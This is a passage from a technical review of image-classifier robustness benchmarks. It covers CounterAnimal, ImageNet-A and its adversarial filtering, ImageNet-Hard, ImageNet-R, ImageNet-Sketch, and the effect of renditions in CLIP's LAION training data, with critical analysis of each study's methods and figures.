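Over all classes, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. This loss is exaggerated because the same model was used to choose the groups. Other CLIP models lost 9 to 24 points. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 8 to 20 points, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 81.4% to 66.1%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to these backgrounds. This contradicts the usual result on the ImageNet test sets, where CLIP models look more robust. Much of the difference comes from comparing models that are not equally accurate to begin with. Pairing models by their score on the easy group gives a different picture:

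| CLIP model | Easy → hard (%) | ImageNet model | Easy → hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1 → 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 → 56.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B data | 82.2 → 66.3 | ResNet-50 | 81.4 → 66.1 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4 → 70.3 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 → 75.0 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B data | 88.6 → 79.1 | ConvNeXt-S | 88.3 → 80.0 |

In three of the four pairs, the scores on the hard group are within a point of each other. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness. The ImageNet models do keep an advantage in some pairs, but it is much smaller than the raw drops suggest.

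The ranking also depends on which model picks the groups. When the team used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of CLIP to pick them, the CLIP models were the more robust ones. The team took this as evidence that the two kinds of training data teach different false cues, which is plausible. The reversal also means that neither version of the test can show which kind of model relies less on backgrounds in general. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP models more robust than linear classifiers on another collection of misleading cues, 50 of them known artefacts of particular datasets.

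### What the two groups compare

The more serious dispute is whether the background explains the drop at all. The easy and hard groups contain photographs of different individual animals, and more than the background changes between them. CounterAnimal compares arctic foxes on snow with arctic foxes on grass, but arctic foxes are white in winter and brown in summer. Ptarmigans, which also appear on snow and on grass, change colour in the same way. A vulture against the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched.

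Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to outline the animal, replaced everything else with grey and cropped the picture to the animal. If the background caused the whole drop, accuracy on the two groups should then have been about equal.

For a large CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. It stayed above 5 points for every CLIP model in the comparison and barely changed for two of them. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are harder for reasons other than the background, perhaps by 8 to 10 points, and that the background is a smaller factor.

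The experiment has weaknesses. A picture usually yields several outlines, and the team used the correct label to choose among them, keeping the one for which the model gave the correct class the highest probability. This probably matters little, because a method that ignored the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. It matters more that animals that blend into their surroundings are harder to outline. If the hard group contains more of these animals, poor outlines could account for part of the remaining gap.

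The team also tried AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that receives the outline as a hint. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP's input still includes the background.

CounterAnimal's drop is best treated as an upper limit, probably a loose one, on the effect of the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs to train a classifier to separate two similar birds on different backgrounds, such as ptarmigans on snow and prairie chickens on grass, and then tests it mainly with the backgrounds reversed. A classifier that has learned only the background will fail almost completely. However, a ptarmigan on grass also tends to have different plumage from one on snow, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the background either.

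### Sorting ImageNet's own pictures

Other researchers sort ordinary ImageNet pictures by how typical their surroundings are. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares the accuracy of 89 models on pictures with strong and weak misleading cues for each class. The models tend to have large accuracy gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. An average over all classes can therefore hide a few classes where models depend very strongly on the cue. The correlation doesn't prove that the cue causes the gaps, since the pictures with weak cues could be harder for every model for another reason.

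In *ConceptScope*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) show where such dependence may come from. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal signals into separate, often recognisable features, and used it to measure how often each feature occurs in a class. They found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

They then split each class's validation pictures by the strength of two kinds of feature, those of the object and those of its most common surroundings. Across 34 models, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. Models did better on clear objects in unusual surroundings than on unclear objects in typical ones, so the object mattered more than the context. However, the features come from a CLIP model, and a weak object signal could mean that the object is small, hidden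 or just a poor match for CLIP's representation of it.

### Making models rely less on the background

The most direct remedy is to train on pictures with random backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, it scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so its background gap disappeared. A network trained on the same number of ordinary pictures had a gap of 20 points. But the Mixed-Rand network scored only 73.2% on ordinary pictures, compared with 86.0% for the other network. Some of that loss probably comes from training on pasted pictures and testing on normal ones. The rest comes from ignoring useful information, because a blurred shape on open water is more likely to be a boat than a car, and people use such context too.

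Masking the background does not require retraining the classifier. In Rubinstein and colleagues' tests, outlining the object and greying out the rest raised a CLIP model's accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 91.9% to 95.2% when the correct label was used to choose the outline. When the method had to find the object without the label, accuracy was 88.6%, lower than with no masking. Separating a picture into objects is now fairly easy, but the method must still select the object to classify.

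A network sometimes contains the information needed for a correct answer even when it answers wrongly. *How Far Is Too Far?* found that when a vision transformer's final answer was wrong, some of its patches often still pointed to the right object. Using these patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. This was measured on the same pictures used to study the failure, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller.

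In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) adjust the network itself. A language model first lists visible features for each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A second model finds these features in the training pictures and marks them with a mask. The researchers then compute a relevance map, which scores each part of a picture from 0 to 1 by how much it contributed to the network's answer, and train the network to move relevance into the mask. For a part with relevance Φ, the penalty is −ln Φ inside the mask and −ln(1 − Φ) outside it, averaged over each region. The penalty for a piece of background is 2.3 at relevance 0.9 and only 0.1 at relevance 0.1.

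A network trained on this penalty alone produces tidy maps but loses much of its accuracy, so Elisha and colleagues add a second term that favors keeping the network's original predictions. The procedure needs only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes. The mask can include helpful context, such as water for a duck or a branch for a lorikeet, whereas earlier methods of this kind marked the entire object and treated everything else as irrelevant.

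They report better accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a synthetic set that varies an object's position, size and rotation. None of these changes only the background, so the gains could come from relying more on the object's parts in general. The relevance maps also match object outlines better, but the fine-tuning trains the network to produce such maps. Comparing the models on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

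## ImageNet-A: photographs kept because a model misclassified them

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by keeping photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, rather than by deliberately varying a particular property such as background or pose. This method, called adversarial filtering, was already used for language tests when *Natural Adversarial Examples* applied it to images. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, these photographs mislead models without any alteration.

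### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that a classifier should not confuse them with each other. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a clear error, whereas confusing similar breeds such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers is forgivable. They avoided overlapping classes, classes that often appear as a backdrop, such as "valley", and classes whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod".

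The team collected candidate photographs with user-supplied labels or tags from sites including iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They then filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50. One had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary 1,000-class network whose scores for the remaining 800 classes the team ignored. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The team discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

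Some mistakes were very common among the remaining photographs, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, so the team kept at most 15 examples of each confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked clear photographs that showed only one class. For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students selected 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in total.

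The human check matters more here than in an ordinary dataset because the filter raises the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose 2% of 10,000 downloaded photographs are mislabelled. Nearly all of these 200 will pass the filter, since the network is unlikely to predict a class that isn't in the picture. If 9% of the 9,800 correctly labelled photographs also pass, that adds 882, and about 18% of the photographs that pass will be mislabelled.

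### Accuracy at release

Classifiers usually scored 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, but most scored below 10% on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs right.

| Model | ImageNet-A (top-1, %) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained again from scratch | 2.2 |
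| VGG-16 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (largest version) | 10.2 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer, added in a 2021 revision) | 28.2 |

The team also tried to improve the retrained ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. They tested several ways of altering the training pictures. The best was CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and raised accuracy to 7.3%. Starting from a network trained on about ten times as many labelled pictures raised accuracy to 11.4%. They concluded that better architectures were a more promising way to improve robustness than either altering the training pictures or adding more of them.

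These scores are of historical interest now, and a later section covers more recent models.

### How shared errors determine the score

ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A because the photographs were selected for its errors, so its score doesn't measure how robust it is. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, measured 0.00% for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. Any other model's score depends on how many of ResNet-50's errors it repeats.

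If a filter with 76% accuracy classifies 1,000 candidate photographs, the team discards the 760 it gets right and keeps the other 240. The table shows how three hypothetical models would do.

| Model | Right on the 760 discarded | Right on the 240 kept | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the filtered set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 760 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Model A: errors independent of the filter's | 578 | 182 | 76 | 76 |
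| Model B: repeats 70% of the filter's errors | 688 | 72 | 76 | 30 |
| Model C: repeats 50% of the filter's errors | 580 | 120 | 70 | 50 |

The filter model, model A and model B are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but they score 0%, 76% and 30% on the filtered set. Model C is the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, but it scores 50% on the filtered set, 20 points higher than model B. If model B had been the filter instead, it would have scored 0% and the original filter model would have scored 30%.

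A comparison between a network similar to ResNet-50 and a very different one, such as a vision transformer, is therefore biased if the similar network tends to repeat more of the filter's errors. The transformer may have a real advantage, but we can't tell from ImageNet-A scores alone how much of the difference is real. A new training method can likewise raise a network's score by changing which errors it makes, without reducing its errors overall.

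The real filter was much stricter than the one in the example, because both networks had to be wrong on all ten crops. This makes the set less dependent on the peculiarities of one network. Retraining a ResNet-50 from scratch raised its score only to 2.2%, so being the exact network used in the filter lowers a network's accuracy by about two percentage points. AlexNet and VGG-16, which have different designs, scored about as low. Most of the photographs must therefore be hard for convolutional networks of that period in general.

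Later results weaken the conclusion about architectures. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested two sets of weights for the same architecture, ResNet-50, from the same software library. The older weights scored 0.2% on ImageNet-A. The newer ones, trained on more heavily altered pictures, scored 16.6%, higher than the 14.6% of a Res2Net-50, one of the improved architectures in the original study. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that altered training pictures might explain part of DeiT's result.

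### What the photographs contain

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of failure. Networks seemed to mistake a familiar background for the object, for example by associating snow with shovels or hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also seemed to rely too much on colour and texture, or to apply a visual pattern too broadly, as when they labelled a tricycle as a bicycle. They classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The team did not count how often each kind of failure occurred.

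Li and colleagues suspected that models misclassified these photographs mainly because the backgrounds were large, cluttered or unusual, as with a stingray lying on the shore. Ten volunteers drew a box around the labelled object in each photograph, but rejected 127 photographs (1.7%) that showed several classes or nothing they could recognise as the labelled object. One photograph labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it, and the apparent cucumber slices in another were eyeshades. The true share of doubtful labels may be higher, since the volunteers knew what they were supposed to find.

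The boxes show that many of the objects are small. The longer side of the box was at most a quarter of the picture's width or height in 41% of the photographs, and more than half in only 29%.

Cropping the photographs to the boxes raised accuracy for every network in the study:

| Model | Whole photograph (%) | Cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
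| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | 59.6 |

Li and colleagues also ran ResNet-50 on the cropped objects at roughly their original size, to separate the effect of removing the background from that of enlarging the object. It scored 16.9%, which they attribute to removing the background. They attribute the remaining 8.2 points to enlargement.

This split is doubtful. ResNet-50 started from zero only because the filtering removed every picture it classified correctly, so any new framing would probably raise its score somewhat, even if the background had no effect. The results for the other networks are better evidence that framing matters. ResNeXt-101, which was not used in the filtering, gained 29 points.

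Removing the background didn't fix every error. Li and colleagues made a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the objects are about as large as in ordinary ImageNet pictures. They kept only the 3,286 photographs that ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping. The best network scored 49.6% on them. Two people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, although Li and colleagues had excluded two others who scored below 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The remaining difficulty probably comes from the objects themselves, including their angle, lighting and partial occlusion, but the study didn't measure how much each contributes.

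ImageNet-A therefore mixes several kinds of shift, namely unusual settings, small objects, clutter and odd appearances. Their proportions depend on ResNet-50's weaknesses, the cap on repeated confusions and the students' choices, so they are weak evidence of how often each problem occurs in photographs generally. Two models with the same score may also have failed for quite different reasons.

An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, or about 30 photographs per class, and its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. On ObjectNet, retraining only the last layer on 16 pictures per class raised accuracy by 16 points. If ImageNet-A's photographs differed from ImageNet's in one consistent way, training on most of them should have helped with the rest. However, the filter also removed the photographs that a ResNet-50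 classified correctly, so the network might lack the features needed to recognise those that remain.

### What zooming in recovers

Taesiri and colleagues tested whether classifiers fail on ImageNet-A because the object is badly framed. They made 324 views of each picture by resizing it to 36 scales and taking nine crops at each scale. They counted a picture as solved if the classifier got at least one view right. By this measure, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 66.7%, and a large CLIP model's rose from 71.3% to 98.5%.

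These figures greatly overstate what zooming can achieve. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so a program that guessed a different class for each view would solve every picture without using any image content. With the 36 most useful views, such guessing would solve 18% of the pictures. ResNet-50 did much better, at 55.7%, but Taesiri and colleagues used the correct labels to choose those views. A practical classifier would also have to decide on its own which view to trust.

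A better test uses no labels from ImageNet-A. The classifier is run on many enlarged crops of each image, and the prediction with the highest confidence is taken as its answer.

| Model | ImageNet: standard crop → zoomed (%) | ImageNet-A: standard crop → zoomed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 → 54.7 | 1.8 → 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 75.8 → 73.2 | 0.2 → 16.1 |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 75.8 → 74.4 | 9.6 → 24.7 |
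| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 → 70.0 | 71.3 → 76.6 |

Zooming made all four models slightly worse on ordinary ImageNet pictures and better on ImageNet-A, which shows that the two sets differ in framing. Li and colleagues' cropping experiment lacked this control. Even after zooming, ViT-B/32 still misclassified three quarters of ImageNet-A.

The objects in ImageNet-A also tend to be in the middle of the picture. When Taesiri and colleagues allowed crops from only one position, the share of pictures ResNet-50 could classify correctly was about 25 percentage points lower at the worst position than at the centre. In ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the difference was about 1 to 5 points. A model could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by enlarging the centre of every picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

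Huang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of ways to adjust CLIP during testing includes ZERO, which classifies many altered copies of each picture and lets the most confident results vote. ZERO raised a CLIP model's average over four test sets by 3.7 points. It improved results by 8.2 points on ImageNet-A, 2.4 on ImageNetV2, 2.7 on ImageNet-R and 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, so ImageNet-A provided more than half of the average gain. Some of this may come from better framing, although Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

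### The case for filtering

Filtering reduces the work of finding difficult photographs. To find 80 good dragonfly pictures, the students had 1,452 candidates to look through rather than 81,413. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ordinary test sets contain many simple close-ups, which a model can classify correctly by relying on the background or another misleading cue. Filtering removes most of these pictures even if nobody knows in advance which cue the model uses, whereas a controlled set such as ObjectNet can test only the factors its makers thought of.

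All the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tried did badly on ImageNet-A, including ones with quite different designs. This wasn't obvious beforehand. They note that in one filtered language test, errors by one model did not reliably carry over to a weaker one. The ImageNet-A results are good evidence that these networks shared weaknesses, but they don't establish how common such failures are. The set is also useful for checking claims about robustness. Several training methods that helped with blur, noise and other synthetic changes hardly raised accuracy on it.

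### ImageNet-Hard: filtering with a stronger model

By 2023, CLIP could correctly classify most of ImageNet-A, so Taesiri and colleagues built a harder set. They ran the large CLIP model on six existing test sets, including the five main ones in this report, and on ImageNet pictures with added fog, snow and other corruptions. They kept a picture only if the model misclassified all 324 views of it, so that bad framing alone could not explain the failure.

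This left 13,925 pictures, many of them with doubtful labels. The team removed 295 that were obviously unusable, including a black picture labelled "great white shark". After students checked the ambiguous ones, the team removed another 2,280, and then 370 from classes that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The final set has 10,980 pictures. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong, so a perfect classifier would score only about 85%.

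The results show how strongly the choice of filter affects a ranking:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A, filtered with ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet-Hard, filtered with CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 75.8 | 0.2 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 9.6 | 18.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 1.9 |

ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and CLIP score within a point of each other on ImageNet. CLIP is far ahead on ImageNet-A, but on ImageNet-Hard it does worse than AlexNet, a 2012 network. The different kinds of pictures in the two sets could explain some changes in rank, but are unlikely to explain why CLIP comes last. CLIP scored highest of the four networks on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and those sets supplied many of the candidate images for ImageNet-Hard.

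Models related to the one used as the filter also did badly. A version of the same CLIP model that takes larger pictures scored 2.0%, and none of 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, reached 16%. The best result, 39.0%, came from an EfficientNet that takes pictures 800 pixels wide. Its lead over the CLIP models doesn't show that it is more robust, because the EfficientNet was not used to choose the pictures.

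Filtering with many models, as Guo did for his hard ImageNetV2 pictures, reduces this problem because no single network determines which pictures remain. The set still favours any model whose errors differ from the group's.

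## ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: renditions instead of photographs

ImageNet's workers rejected drawings and paintings, so its training set contains very few images like the sketches and other renditions in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes but only 36.1% on the renditions.

A low score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch shows that a model copes poorly with unfamiliar styles only if those styles were rare in its training data. That is a fair assumption for models trained only on ImageNet, but not for models trained on images scraped from the web, which include millions of renditions.

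### Sketches from Google's image search

Wang, Ge and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). For each class, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and started with 100 images. They then deleted by hand any irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes. For example, a search for "sketch of crane" could return birds or machines, and ImageNet has a class for each.

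Some classes had fewer than 50 images after this cleaning, so the team added flipped and rotated copies. These copies make the set look larger than it is, because a model that recognises a sketch will usually recognise its mirror image too. Rotation also changes the object's pose, which is unrelated to style.

### Renditions from Flickr

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected ImageNet-R mainly from Flickr. They searched for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers then used a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface to select the correct images, such as renditions of lighthouses for the search "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students checked the remaining images for any that were mislabelled or fitted more than one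 class.

The team chose the 200 classes partly for practical reasons, because artists depict some objects, such as strawberries, more often than others, such as radiators. As with ImageNet-A, they also avoided classes that are easy to confuse. They were wary of classes such as "triceratops", for which ImageNet itself already contains many renditions.

ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches per class, so for ImageNet-R's 200 classes, up to 10,000 drawings could have come from it, or a third of ImageNet-R. Because the sets overlap, a model's scores on them are not independent evidence, and an average that includes both counts some drawings twice.

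Neither paper describes using a classifier to select images, although the search engines may have used image recognition to rank their results. Both sets therefore avoid the problems of such filtering, including a higher share of wrong labels. Guo found that 28% of the ImageNet validation images that one ResNet-50 misclassified had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all validation images.

### First scores

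AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 12.0% top-1 and 24.8% top-5. Its top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set is about 56%, roughly 44 points higher.

Wang and colleagues' method adds small classifiers to an early layer of the network. Each tries to name the object from one small patch of the image, and training penalises the network when they succeed, so the network has to combine information from across the image. This raised AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches to 13.1%. The new version got 1,617 sketches right that the original had missed, but it missed 1,098 that the original had got right.

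*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports a larger gain from passing training images through random filters, which alter colours and fine texture but mostly preserve outlines. An AlexNet trained this way scored 18.1%, compared with 10.3% without the filters.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet-R with its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. They reported error rates, which the table shows as accuracies.

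| Model | ImageNet, same 200 classes (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained first on about ten times as many labelled images | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on adversarial examples | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50, with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 93.8 | 42.5 | 51.3 |
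| ResNeXt-101, trained first on a billion Instagram images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 20.1 |

The network trained on adversarial examples has the smallest gap of the four ResNet-50s but also the lowest accuracy on renditions. Its gap is small because its accuracy on photographs dropped by 17 points.

DeepAugment and AugMix both alter training images. DeepAugment passes each image through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been randomly distorted, and AugMix combines simple changes such as shifting an image or reducing its number of tones. Together they raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and hardly changed its accuracy on photographs. On ImageNet-A, they raised it only from 2.2% to 3.9%. The weakness they fix seems to matter much more for renditions than for ImageNet-A's photographs, which were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

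All these scores are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues report no human score for ImageNet-R either, but they cite experiments in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

### What changes along with the style

A sketch differs from a photograph in several ways at once, and most of them could affect accuracy.

The images in ImageNet-Sketch have no colour. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing colour on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 92% to 87.7% when they turned the test images grey. The drop could be quite different on ImageNet, which has many more classes that differ in colour, such as birds. Running a classifier on grey versions of the ImageNet validation photographs would show how much of the drop on the sketches comes from colour.

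Many drawings also lack a background. A sketched fish on white paper has no water around it, so a classifier that uses water as a clue loses that clue as well as the texture of the scales. Photos of toys and sculptures do have backgrounds, but often unusual ones. For example, a plush shark may be lying on a bed.

Renditions also change an object's shape. Cartoonists enlarge heads and eyes, origami reduces an animal to a few flat surfaces, and plush toys are rounder than the animals they represent. A classifier that relies entirely on accurate outlines can therefore misclassify ImageNet-R images.

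Other differences probably make renditions easier to classify, because people who draw an object tend to choose a typical example, show it from a recognisable side and leave out clutter. The accuracy gap might have been even larger if the photographs had been equally clear. Nobody seems to have matched the two kinds of image on these properties, so the size of the effect is unknown.

ImageNet-R mixes different types of rendition, which makes its overall score harder to interpret. A photograph of a bronze lion has real shadows, perspective and setting, and only the lion's material is wrong, while a line drawing has almost none of these real features. Two models could have the same ImageNet-R score even if one recognises sculptures well and the other cartoons. The search terms would have allowed a separate score for each type of rendition, but Hendrycks and colleagues published only the total.

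ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its more uniform images make it the better choice for studying a single style. But some of those classes are hard to tell apart even in colour photographs, and a black-and-white sketch may not show the difference. ImageNet-R leaves out most of these classes, so comparing a model's overall scores on the two sets doesn't show whether sketches are harder than other renditions. A fair comparison would use only the ImageNet-Sketch images from ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

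### Photographs and wrong labels in the sets

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each set by hand to check how many are renditions. They counted an image as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and as natural if it preserved fine texture.

| | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the full set | 50,889 | 30,000 |
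| Renditions in the sample (%) | 93.7 | 85.9 |
| Natural images in the sample (%) | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Mixed or unclear (%) | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| Images in the cleaned version | 34,564 | 15,847 |

Both sets contain some natural images, which are easier for a model trained on photographs, but too few to change a score by more than a few points. The larger unclear group in ImageNet-R includes borderline cases such as a sculpture surrounded by real objects or a tattoo on a clearly visible arm.

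The team also made cleaned versions with an automatic classifier, keeping only the images it classified as renditions with high confidence. This removed almost half of ImageNet-R, though only about a seventh of the hand-labelled sample were not renditions. Most of the discarded images must therefore have been renditions that the classifier couldn't identify with high confidence. The cleaned ImageNet-R tests classifiers on obvious renditions, so its scores aren't comparable with those on the original.

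Wrong labels are a separate problem. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates their number from images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, give the same answer. On ImageNet photographs, with corrected labels, this shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time. On ImageNet-Sketch, it contradicted the official label 13.38% of the time. If the models are as reliable on sketches as on photographs, the excess must come from wrong labels:

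(0.1338 − 0.0474) × 33,120 ≈ 2,861 images,

where 33,120 is the number of sketches on which the models agreed. That is 5.6% of the set. The same calculation for ImageNet-R gives 456 images, or 1.5%.

The paper presents these numbers as minimum estimates, since they leave out every image on which the models disagreed. But the assumption behind them is doubtful, because two models may well make the same mistake more often on sketches than on photographs. For instance, both might name the same wrong breed of terrier when a drawing doesn't show the coat's colour. Some of the 2,861 labels could therefore be correct. The difference between the two sets is more believable, because ImageNet-R had two rounds of checking and avoids the most confusable classes.

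The correct label for some renditions is a matter of convention. The same relabelling project had to decide whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and eventually marked renditions with a separate attribute. ImageNet-R treats a toy gun as a gun, so a model that has learned to distinguish toys from real objects can score lower as a result.

### Renditions in the training data

Training first on a billion Instagram images raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%, by far the largest improvement in the ImageNet-R table. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against reading this as better generalization, because people post a lot of art on Instagram and nobody had removed it from the training data. They wrote that without examining those images, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network at all. Extra training on a larger part of ImageNet, which excludes renditions,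 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.1 points. But the Instagram set was about a hundred times larger, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of images from the effect of their number.

The same question applies to CLIP models. Many train on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200 million images, and estimated how many of these were renditions.

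| Training set | Renditions, cautious minimum (%) | Renditions, best estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| LAION, without near-duplicates | 7.9 | 13.9 |

Even the minimum amounts to about 16 million renditions in LAION, more than twelve times the size of the whole ImageNet training set.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed training images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and four other test sets. CLIP still did well on the test sets, which suggested that it had learned something more general than the test images. But at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, so the models had still seen many cartoons, though not the same ones as in the test sets.

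### Retraining CLIP without renditions

To find out how much those renditions contribute, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP models from scratch without them. One annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and held out the rest for checking. They set the confidence threshold for accepting an image so that 98% of accepted images were classified correctly on one part of the held-out set. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions, and left most of LAION in neither dataset.

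The main experiment compares four CLIP models of the same design, each trained on 57 million images. One was trained only on LAION-Natural, two on mixtures in which 13 or 16 million renditions replaced natural images, and the fourth on a random sample of LAION. The table gives average accuracy on five photographic test sets and seven rendition sets. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from the DomainNet collection (paintings, clip art, infographics and two kinds of drawing).

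| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) | Renditions, cleaned sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions reduced accuracy on the rendition sets by almost half, while accuracy on photographs changed by no more than a point. The proportional loss on the rendition sets was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

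On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch alone, the CLIP model trained only on natural images was much closer to the trend of ImageNet-trained ResNets than the other CLIP models were. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, its effective robustness was about the same as that of CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION data. CLIP's advantage on renditions therefore comes largely from training on renditions, but its advantage on unusual photographs must have another source.

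Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe this as conclusive. The evidence is strong, mainly because replacing some photographs with renditions restored the accuracy without adding any images, but it has weaknesses. The team didn't control which objects appear in each training set, so removing renditions may also have removed most pictures of certain classes. The filter also removed ambiguous images, which could help a model connect drawings with real objects. Finally, 57 million images is a small training set for CLIP. The steady proportional loss suggests, but doesn't prove, that the result would hold for larger sets.

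On the other hand, LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions. In a separate hand-labelled sample, 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were renditions or ambiguous. A model trained on no renditions at all might do slightly worse.

Some of what CLIP learns from photographs does transfer to renditions. A model trained only on natural images recognised 22% of the renditions, far more than guessing would achieve with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But adding a few million renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

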